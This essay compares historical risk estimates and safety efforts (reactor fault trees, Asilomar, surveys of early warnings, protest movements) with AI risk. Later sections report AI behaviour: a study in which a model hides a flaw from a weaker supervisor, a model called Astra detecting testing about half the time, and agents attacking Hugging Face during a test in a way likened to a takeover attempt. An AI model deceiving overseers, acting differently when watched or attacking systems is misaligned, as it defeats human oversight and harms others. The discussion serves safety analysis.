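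The US Atomic Energy Commission published its first major study of reactor accidents, WASH-740, in March 1957, before any large commercial reactor was running. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor 30 miles from a city that released half its radioactive material into the air. They estimated that this could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. They did not know how to calculate the probability of a major accident, and the experts they asked gave estimates ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

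Insurers saw the same difficulty and offered only $60 million of cover per reactor. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage. When Brookhaven scientists updated their estimates for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release those results until 1973.

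### How a fault tree works

By then reactors were common enough that critics wanted to know the probability of a large failure. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate it. His team's study, WASH-1400, took about three years and appeared in 1975. There had been too few accidents to estimate the probability from directly, so the team calculated it from the failure rates of small parts. They drew event trees, which follow an accident forwards from its start, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to everything that could cause it.

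A simplified fault tree shows how such an estimate works. Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling once every ten years and then depends on two backup pumps. Each pump has a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. But both pumps use the same power supply, which has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Both also need open valves, and there is a one in 200 chance that a worker has left both valves shut after maintenance. Any of these causes would be enough to stop the cooling, so their probabilities roughly add up:

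| Causes included | Chance that backup cooling fails | Estimated rate of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps break | 0.0001 | once in 100,000 years |
| Also a power failure | 0.0011 | once in 9,100 years |
| Also shut valves | 0.0061 | once in 1,600 years |

An analyst who considered only the pumps would underestimate the danger by a factor of 61, even with perfect data on them. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to be sure that the tree includes every cause, especially a mistake that disables several safeguards at once. Leveson warned of the same problem in software, where separately written programs can share the same fault.

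Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt once every 20,000 years of operation and that most such accidents would kill few people or none. Their summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. The NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the panel praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

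### Three Mile Island as a test

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied cooling water stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Workers had left the valves on the backup supply shut, as in the example above. Operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and a presidential commission concluded that the delay did not much affect the outcome. The more serious fault was a relief valve that stuck open and let water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

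By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years had been right, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2.5%. This suggests the estimate was too low, though a single accident can't show by how much. Rasmussen's team had also studied two particular reactors of different designs. The team deserves credit for finding that small leaks and human error were a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on, since the Three Mile Island accident involved both a small leak and human error.

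The worldwide record supports the same conclusion. Civil reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, and five of their cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 if Fukushima counts once. Either rate is several times what Rasmussen's team estimated, although the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design and no Western-style containment.

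The team estimated consequences more accurately. The containment at Three Mile Island held, and the commission expected too few extra cancers for anyone to detect. Fault trees have also proved useful for comparing weaknesses within a plant, because an engineer can learn which valve to fix first even if the estimate of total risk is wrong.

### Whether safety rules made energy more dangerous

Regulators required many changes after Three Mile Island, some of them to half-built plants. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, after adjusting for inflation. If so, the rules may have led to more deaths, because utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead.

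Coal power is far deadlier than nuclear power. Our World in Data estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.03 from nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, generating that electricity from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, while the reactor would kill about one person every four years. Cancelling one reactor and burning coal instead could therefore cause almost 8,000 deaths over 40 years. Modern coal plants with good filters kill fewer people than this, and a reactor may replace gas, which is much safer than coal, but both are still deadlier than nuclear power on these figures.

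The argument is weakest on how much of the cost was due to safety rules. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates made slow projects ruinously expensive. MIT researchers reported in 2020 that more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Regulation caused some of those expenses, so its effect is hard to separate from other causes. South Korea regulated safety and still reduced its construction costs by building similar reactors repeatedly.

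Defenders of the rules can also reply that the rules partly explain nuclear power's low death rate. Without a strong containment building, Three Mile Island might have released far more radiation and ended nuclear power in the United States. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum prompted by the accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. These cases are a good reason to keep the most effective safeguards, but they don't justify every rule. Regulators judged each new requirement mainly by how much safer it made the reactor, and nobody had the job of counting deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead. Some of the later rules probably did more harm than good, though we can't tell from the evidence how many.

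### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists worried about joining DNA from different species before the technique worked well. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. Berg could not rule this out and postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made the technique easy enough for many laboratories to use.

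In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group had no evidence that either was dangerous and no power to enforce a ban, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. They were asking for a delay in experiments, whereas Szilard had asked physicists in 1939 to keep quiet about their results, and Joliot-Curie had refused.

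About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed sealed rooms or had to wait. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also promoted using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Producing a suitable strain took about a year, longer than many participants had expected.

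The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and prohibited some experiments, including most deliberate releases. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding. In 1981 the agency penalised Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, for using recombinant DNA in patients abroad without approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city.

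Congress considered several bills to regulate the research nationally but passed none, partly because new evidence was reassuring. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was too weak to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was much less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. The NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by 1982 most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

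### Prudent, needless or too narrow

Berg defended Asilomar for the rest of his life, arguing that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves and that the research then flourished. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the pause was a mistake that delayed useful work because of an imaginary danger.

Watson was probably right that the danger was small. After the NIH relaxed the rules, laboratories did vastly more of these experiments with fewer precautions, and no epidemic followed. Regulators rarely get such a clear test, because they usually leave their rules in place. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and waiting did little harm. The strictest limits affected some kinds of experiment for a few years, and human insulin made by engineered bacteria still reached patients in 1982. The organisers also made the rules easy to loosen, which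 reactor regulators rarely did. Given what the organisers knew, the pause was a reasonable precaution, even though it prevented little or no harm.

The Asilomar conference's narrow scope is harder to defend. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes so that they could agree on laboratory safety in three and a half days. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the conference while it was starting a secret programme to develop biological weapons with genetic methods. Voluntary guidelines for grant-holders could hardly have stopped that programme, and the 1972 treaty banning such weapons did not. The conference also concentrated on new organisms, although known ones were more dangerous. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a medical photographer. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed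 at least 66 people. A few experts could anticipate a hazard in their own research, but they chose a problem that their profession could solve.

### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark told the Guardian that his estimate was about 90%. He hopes that if several companies calculated it and got similar results, governments would be more willing to cooperate on safety rules.

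*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* studies whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% of the available points. The researchers had AI models play four games that stand in for supervision. In one, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and another tries to find it. They then worked out the best way to arrange supervision in steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, supervision succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game, but 9% to 14% of the time in the other three.

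The chance of failure therefore ranges from 48% to 91% depending on the game, and the calculation doesn't show which game most resembles controlling a real system. LA-602 used firmer inputs. The fusion rate of nitrogen was unknown, but the size of the nucleus gave a plausible upper limit, and physicists could later measure the true rate with a small accelerator. No one has found a comparable limit on how well an AI system might deceive its supervisors. Tests on weaker systems help only if the trend continues in stronger ones, and a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The risk from AI also depends on what developers build and how carefully they use it, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way whoever is studying it.

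Supervising AI in steps raises the same problem as the reactor's backup pumps, which is that the safeguards may fail together. If the supervisors fail independently, the chance that they all succeed is the product of their individual chances. But models trained on similar data may all fail to notice the same trick, just as one worker can shut both valves. People would also have to agree on what counts as losing control of AI, whereas it was always clear what igniting the atmosphere meant.

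For now, an estimate of AI risk would be closer to the expert guesses in WASH-740 than to the calculation in LA-602. It could still be worth attempting if developers published their reasoning, because outsiders could then look for causes of accidents that the estimate had left out. The Lewis panel did this for reactors, but nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do it for the bomb.

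## How often early warnings and safety movements succeeded

Szilard's secrecy and the Asilomar conference are well known partly because such early action is unusual, and two examples can't show how often it works. Arguments about AI also tend to mix up two base rates. The first is how often people who work on a distant danger reduce it. The second is how often a safety movement, meaning an organised campaign to restrain a technology or make it safer, gets what it wants. These rates can differ because a campaign can win even if the danger is imaginary, and an expert who is right about a danger can still change nothing.

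### The search for prescient actions

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) is the most direct attempt to find early work on distant dangers. It defines a prescient action as specific work on a severe and complex problem, done decades before the problem arrives, with little feedback, no experience of similar problems and no wider concern among scientists. Much work on AI risk fits that description.

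The survey covered 20 leads, which came from internet searches, colleagues and a bounty for good suggestions. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each. He scored the cases from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average:

| Criterion | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Years between the action and the threat | 20 | 45% |
| Lack of feedback | 10 | 23% |
| Complexity of the prediction | 5 | 11% |
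| Novelty of the threat | 3 | 7% |
| Severity of the threat | 2 | 5% |
| Lack of concern among other scientists | 2 | 5% |
| How specific the solution was to the threat | 2 | 5% |

For comparison, Korzekwa also scored Szilard and Asilomar, two cases AI Impacts had already studied in depth. Szilard scored 7.24, higher than any new case. The closest was antibiotic resistance, at 7.11. Asilomar scored 5.70, lower than 11 of the new cases. The lowest score, about 3.2, went to the American response to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s.

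AI Impacts found no clear example of a prescient action but thought six cases deserved more research. It describes five: early warnings about antibiotic resistance, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a project to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break, preparations for solar storms that could wreck power grids, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. The sixth seems to be a 2006 conference on the same kind of encryption, but Korzekwa couldn't find enough information to score it.

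The ranking depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Korzekwa gave each case a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate, and the high estimates were on average 80% above the low ones. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's score.

The highest-scoring new case, Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance, may also rest on a mistake. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, said in his 1945 Nobel lecture that taking too little of it could make bacteria resistant. AI Impacts says this was more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. That is roughly right for the bacteria that most often cause pneumonia, but doctors had found resistant staphylococci in patients by 1942. The scoring formula gives 9.6 points for a lead of 20 years and 2.75 for no lead. If Korzekwa entered 20 years, changing it to zero would cut the case's overall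 score from 7.11 to about 4.0, well below Asilomar's.

These findings don't give a success rate, because the scores measure how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, not whether the action worked. Fleming's advice, for example, was sound, but resistance spread anyway. Finding no clear example among 20 leads also doesn't mean that all 20 failed. People may rarely have tried to solve such problems decades ahead, or half an hour may be too short to recognise the cases where they did.

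### Whether people who prepare get feedback

The cases differed most from the usual picture of AI risk in that people got more feedback. On a scale where higher scores meant less feedback, the cases averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. Even efforts that seemed to allow no practice allowed some. Before Hurricane Katrina, officials could learn from earlier hurricanes. Switzerland planned to defend itself from fortifications in the Alps, and its generals could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons worked.

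AI Impacts offers two interpretations of this. One is that feedback is usually available, so people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too, even if they can't yet see where it will come from. The other is that AI is unusual, because humanity may have only one chance to control a system more capable than itself.

The survey cannot show which of them is right, because it assumes that AI work gets little feedback without measuring it. Both may be partly right. Swiss planners learned a lot about weapons but never found out whether their defences would hold, because nobody attacked. AI developers likewise learn from systems that misbehave on a small scale, but it is unclear how much of that applies to systems that could overpower them.

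### An earlier list of long-range predictions

In 2013, before AI Impacts looked for such cases, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to strengthen an objection to MIRI's own work, that even if advanced AI arrives this century, nobody could know so far ahead what to do about it. Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013) lists 13 possible cases, compiled with Muehlhauser, in which people predicted something ten or more years ahead and acted on it. The cases run from Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide in 1896 to plans for deflecting asteroids in the 1990s, and include Szilard's patent, Asilomar and China's one-child policy.

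Sinick's results appeared that September in MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013). He found that *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 study of population and resources, made a careful conditional claim that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. He had expected a failed prophecy, and both critics and defenders had often misdescribed the study. By contrast, he thought the mathematician Norbert Wiener had been naive to predict that automation would soon make unskilled workers unemployable and cause a slump far worse than the Great Depression.

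Arrhenius is the most instructive case. He correctly predicted that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn them. He also mistakenly welcomed the warming, so anyone who had acted on his forecast would have burned more coal. A warning can be right about the mechanism and still be useless or harmful as advice, which is a reason to score the parts of a prediction separately.

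Sinick was less impressed by Szilard than AI Impacts later was. He thought it obvious that a concentrated source of energy could become a weapon and that a Jewish refugee would want to keep such a weapon from the Nazis. He also concluded that it would take many hours of research just to learn whether the one-child policy had done more good than harm. MIRI drew no confident conclusion about long-range planning from so few cases.

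Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, made the sharpest criticism of the list in a comment on the original post. He called its ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless" because many of the cases were famous as a result of the people involved having been right or influential. JonahS replied that this was too strong, but agreed that he was looking for systematic differences between the predictions that worked and those that failed, not simply counting successes.

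### Technologies that protesters helped to restrain

Most evidence on safety movements comes from individual campaigns. In his book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues that general-purpose technologies always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both gave way. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that even a temporary delay can matter. He also thinks general-purpose technologies are the wrong reference class for this question, because individual tinkerers developed many of the older ones, whereas a few large companies build the leading AI models amid rivalry between the United States and China. He looked instead for technologies that had similar commercial and political forces behind them and critics who feared a catastrophe.

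He settled on six outcomes. For each, he estimated how likely it was with the protests and how likely it would have been without them, then subtracted the second from the first. An estimate of 40 percentage points could mean that the outcome was 60% likely with protests and 20% likely without.

| Technology | Outcome | What protest added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Harvard shelved the SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
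| Geoengineering | British researchers cancelled the SPICE experiment | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet warheads by 1995 | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandoned its bomb programme in 1968 | 1–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan moved towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Nuclear weapons | The superpowers signed arms treaties in 1987 and 1991 | 5–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Britain adopted stricter climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
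| Nuclear power | Germany closed its reactors between 2011 and 2023 | 10–30 |
| CFCs | The United States and others passed bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| CFCs | Governments tightened the ozone treaty in 1990 | 1–10 |
| Genetically modified crops | European governments stopped approving new ones | 30–50 |

CFCs are ozone-destroying chemicals that were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

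The two geoengineering experiments show how Harrison reached his numbers. In early 2021 the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard to cancel a test flight that would not have released any particles. An advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, so protest was probably the main reason. The SPICE team postponed its British experiment in September 2011, hours before campaigners published their open letter against it. The team's chief scientist later blamed the postponement on a conflict of interest over a patent. The team had expected opposition, so protest may have had some influence, but much less than at Harvard.

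Protesters in Kazakhstan forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The country gave up its inherited warheads mostly because the United States paid for their removal and supplied the experts. The chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty on CFCs when it realised it could make money from substitutes. Harrison sees no such substitute for the most advanced AI models, so their developers are less likely to welcome a phase-out.

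Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case and warns that he may have missed important facts. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. His numbers are best read as one informed person's guesses.

The midpoints of his 11 estimates average about 24 percentage points. But he chose cases in which somebody had at least partly restrained the technology and protest might have helped. Such cases can show that protest sometimes works against powerful interests, but not how often it does. If for each of his outcomes there were three others in which protesters achieved nothing, the average would drop to about 6 points. He also excluded some technologies that governments abandoned for other reasons, such as an American supersonic airliner that lost its funding in 1971 after its costs soared.

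He acknowledges that he also didn't ask whether the protesters were right. Germany closed nuclear reactors, which cause far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, so the movement against them may well have increased deaths. If success means making people safer, the campaign against CFCs succeeded, but the German one probably didn't.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Harrison studied one of the six cases, the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, in much more depth. He spent 70 to 80 hours on it and surveyed six expert historians. The biotechnology companies were rich and well connected, and no accident had shown that their crops were dangerous. Even so, between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

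Two events largely unrelated to GM crops set off this change. The outbreak of mad cow disease made Europeans distrust what officials told them about food, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, made genetic science look unnatural. Campaigners used the attention well, attacking companies such as Monsanto as unjust instead of arguing about probabilities. They also persuaded supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, beginning with the British chain Iceland in March 1998. Some protests involved only a few people in costumes. European countries could impose their own bans, so campaigners didn't have to win everywhere at once. By June 1999, enough governments were refusing new approvals to create a moratorium in practice.

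In 2023 Harrison concluded that a pause in AI development would be hard to win in the short run. Green parties in several governments had supported the campaign against GM crops, whereas nobody in power seemed to support a pause. He also doubted that boycotts would work, because AI companies were already losing money in the hope of future profits and didn't depend on current sales.

The GM case is the best evidence that a movement can beat a strong industry even when no disaster has happened. It is also evidence that a movement can win without being right about the danger. American farmers went on to plant GM crops on more than 70 million hectares, and researchers have found no sign that the approved foods are less safe to eat than ordinary ones.

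### False alarms and Bourgon's answer

Some well-known warnings were plainly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines killed a few million. Even if better wheat and rice averted the disaster, Ehrlich had written that no emergency programme could prevent it. The new varieties can't be credited to his warning, because plant breeders had started developing them in the 1940s.

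The book scored 5.99 in the AI Impacts survey, slightly above Asilomar. It predicted a severe and novel problem, and Ehrlich acted with little support from other scientists and little feedback. So we can't judge whether a warning is true by how closely the case resembles AI risk. A close resemblance may even make the warning less likely to be true, because predictions are easier to get wrong when nobody can check them.

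On 26 November 2025, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that racing to build AI smarter than any human would probably end in human extinction (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative member, said that scientists had once claimed a person travelling in a car at 100 km an hour would die, and that many people had expected the internet to end work. He asked what was so different this time.

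In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Bourgon agreed that many people who warned about earlier general-purpose technologies were wrong, "but some of them were right sometimes", and gave nuclear weapons as his example. He said AI was different in kind because it could do the thinking itself and so "automate the process of automation". He added that Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two founders of the field, were already asking how anyone could control a machine much cleverer than its makers.

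Bourgon concedes that many past alarms were wrong, without saying what share, and argues that AI belongs in a different reference class. This is a reasonable reply to the base rate, but nearly everyone who raises an alarm believes their case is different. The claim therefore needs its own evidence about how AI systems behave and how fast they are improving, which history can't supply. Nuclear weapons are also an awkward example because they are not a general-purpose technology.

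Hardy's evidence was even weaker. People tell the story about deadly speed more often about early trains than about cars, and they usually don't name a scientist who said it. Repeating warnings that nobody gave makes the people who worried about past technologies look more foolish than they were.

### How the choice of cases changes the rate

A rough count shows that a base rate of this kind can support only weak conclusions. We can more or less judge whether the danger was real for ten of the warnings discussed so far. It was real in five cases: Watt on high-pressure boilers, Henderson on leaded petrol, Szilard on the atomic bomb, Ware on shared computers and Fleming on penicillin. It was absent or small in four: Teller's burning atmosphere, the gene-splicing experiments of 1974, Ehrlich's famines and, so far, Wiener's mass unemployment. The tenth warning was about Y2K, the risk that old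 programs that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. People still dispute how serious it was.

| Reference class | Warnings | Danger was real | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 5 or 6 | 50–60% |
| Computing and automation (Ware, Wiener, Y2K) | 3 | 1 or 2 | 33–67% |
| Worldwide catastrophe (Szilard, Teller, Ehrlich, Wiener) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Worldwide catastrophe, plus 20 failed religious prophecies | 24 | 1 | 4% |

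People can start from 4% if they want to dismiss AI risk or 60% if they want to take it seriously, and neither figure involves an arithmetical mistake. AI Impacts had preparations for a religious apocalypse among its 20 leads, so there is precedent for including religious prophecies, though it may seem unfair.

The list of ten is a biased sample. Suppose people issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right. If historians record 16 of the right ones and only 8 of the wrong ones, two thirds of the recorded warnings will be right, compared with a fifth of all warnings. A sceptic who collects embarrassing predictions might record 4 right warnings and 40 wrong ones, and only 9% of that list would be right. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser writes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that came true, while sceptics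 list the failures.

A better method is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results. Luu, a blogger, did this by taking his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. This stops the author from picking favourites, though some people may be on the list because a striking prediction came true. Tracking today's forecasts would be better still, but the results would take ten years or more. The blog Cold Takes describes a wide search for a systematic record of past futurists, which mainly found that their accuracy is hard to judge. Any starting estimate of how likely a new warning is to be right should therefore be a wide range.

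### Disasters that people prevented

In all five cases where the danger was real, the warning failed to prevent most of the harm. Engineers went on building high-pressure boilers, drivers breathed lead for 50 years, and the Ware report stayed secret until 1975. This count is biased against early warnings, because successful ones leave no disaster to show they were right and so are left out or counted as false alarms.

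Counting disasters understates how many warnings were correct, and the error grows as a society gets better at preventing harm. In the example of 100 warnings, suppose people act in time to avert 10 of the 20 real dangers. Only 10 disasters happen, and anyone who counts disasters will conclude that 90 of the warnings were false, when only 80 were. If people averted all 20, every warning would look false.

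This is also an easy excuse for a bad prediction, so it helps to check what happened in places that ignored the warning. By common estimates, companies and governments spent more than $300 billion on Y2K repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong either in countries that had done much less, such as Italy and South Korea, which suggests some of the money was wasted. It doesn't show that all of it was, because those countries also used software that foreign makers had already repaired. AI Impacts adds that the problem was easy to fix even for people who started late.

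Warnings about GM foods got a similar test, because Americans ate the foods and Europeans mostly didn't. Scientists could check the warning about CFCs by measuring the ozone layer instead. They found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, before most of the predicted skin cancers could occur, so few people now call the warning a false alarm.

A worldwide catastrophe would leave no unaffected place for comparison. If developers adopt strong precautions and no AI catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the precautions were necessary. Partial tests may still be possible, such as checking whether less careful developers have more serious incidents.

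### The AI safety movement in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025 AI safety hardly had a movement to compare with these cases. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that successful movements need shared grievances, an event that triggers public anger, leaders with a story to tell, money and politicians open to change. People liked their chatbots too much to be angry about AI, and there had been only scattered protests over particular harms, such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and campaigns against police facial recognition.

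Street protests about losing control of AI were small. In June 2025 a few dozen supporters of PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on the most powerful models, gathered outside Google DeepMind's office in London. That September a handful of people went on hunger strike outside the offices of DeepMind and Anthropic. Campaigners against GM food succeeded with small numbers, but they could put pressure on supermarkets. Other groups lobbied politicians directly. ControlAI reports that one staff member briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026, but that number doesn't show whether the briefings influenced them.

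The largest public appeal came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 a day later. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The letter's signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing development down, in case they are needed, saying that no company or country wants to hold back alone. Some news coverage overstated this request. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)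 described it as an appeal to the government to slow development down.

None of Harrison's six movements had so many allies inside the companies it wanted to restrain. The nearest precedent for the letter is one that about 3,000 Google employees signed in 2018 against Project Maven, which applied AI to military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse. The signers of 2026 want governments to coordinate an entire industry, whereas the Google employees wanted one company to give up one contract. The 2026 request is closer to what Szilard needed in 1939, when his effort failed because of a single refusal in Paris.

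The idea quickly gained powerful supporters. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the release of more powerful systems. Leaders of some other large companies then backed a slowdown (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had already paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve its security, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

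By Harrison's measure, the employees' letter probably added little to that pause. OpenAI had alarming results of its own, and in July its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack went almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In lectures that November, he said developers should probably slow down now. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if they built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

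The attack may turn out to be the triggering event that the movement lacked in 2025. The movement has broader support than when Harrison wrote. By early December 2026, two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and politicians of both main parties were worried, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). A similar share of people in France opposed GM crops when European governments stopped approving them.

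The commercial pressure is much stronger, though. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether Astra was safe, partly because the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. The company's safety rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

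On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing five elements that every AI law should at least contain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, and that even the standards it hopes its rivals will copy are far too weak. In early December the companies were still deciding for themselves when to slow down, so the letter's central request had not been met.

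## How large the effects of earlier technologies were and how large AI's may be

Earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to transform the economy. Economists have estimated how much steam, electricity and computing added to productivity each year, and steam and electricity took decades to add much. Many people who want to slow AI down expect it to transform the economy much faster, within years. The estimates are a useful starting point for forecasts about AI, but they measure economic benefit, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is and how much early safety work can achieve.

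### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting divides a country's economic growth into the part due to more capital (such as machines and buildings), the part due to more labour, and a remainder called total factor productivity. The remainder grows when people get more output from the same capital and labour, for instance through better technology or organisation. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses the standard formula:

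Output growth = (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth) + total factor productivity growth

For example, British output grew by 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873. Crafts gives capital a 40% share of income and labour 60%, and his figures imply that capital grew by 2.25% a year and labour by 1.25%. Capital therefore contributed 0.9 percentage points (0.4 × 2.25) and labour 0.75 points (0.6 × 1.25). The remaining 0.75 points of the 2.4 are total factor productivity growth.

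Economists can apply the same method to a single technology. Between 1850 and 1870, railways added 0.26 percentage points to yearly growth in British output per worker. Of this, 0.12 points came from railway capital per worker, which grew by 5.9% a year while railway profits were 2.1% of national output. The other 0.14 points came from the railways' own productivity, which grew by 3.5% a year while railway output was equal to 4% of national output. In the previous 20 years, railway capital per worker had grown almost four times as fast, but railways had added only 0.16 points because they were still a small part of the economy. A new technology can therefore improve and spread quickly for years before it makes much difference to national growth.

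The method has two main weaknesses. It counts all the money invested in railways as part of their effect, although investors would otherwise have put some of it into canals or mills. It also leaves out spillovers, such as the better factory layouts that electric motors make possible, unless someone estimates them separately.

### What steam, electricity and computing added

The figures for steam and computing below come from the same paper. The electricity figures come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001). They measure growth in total output instead of output per worker or per hour, which makes them slightly higher.

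| Technology | Period | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
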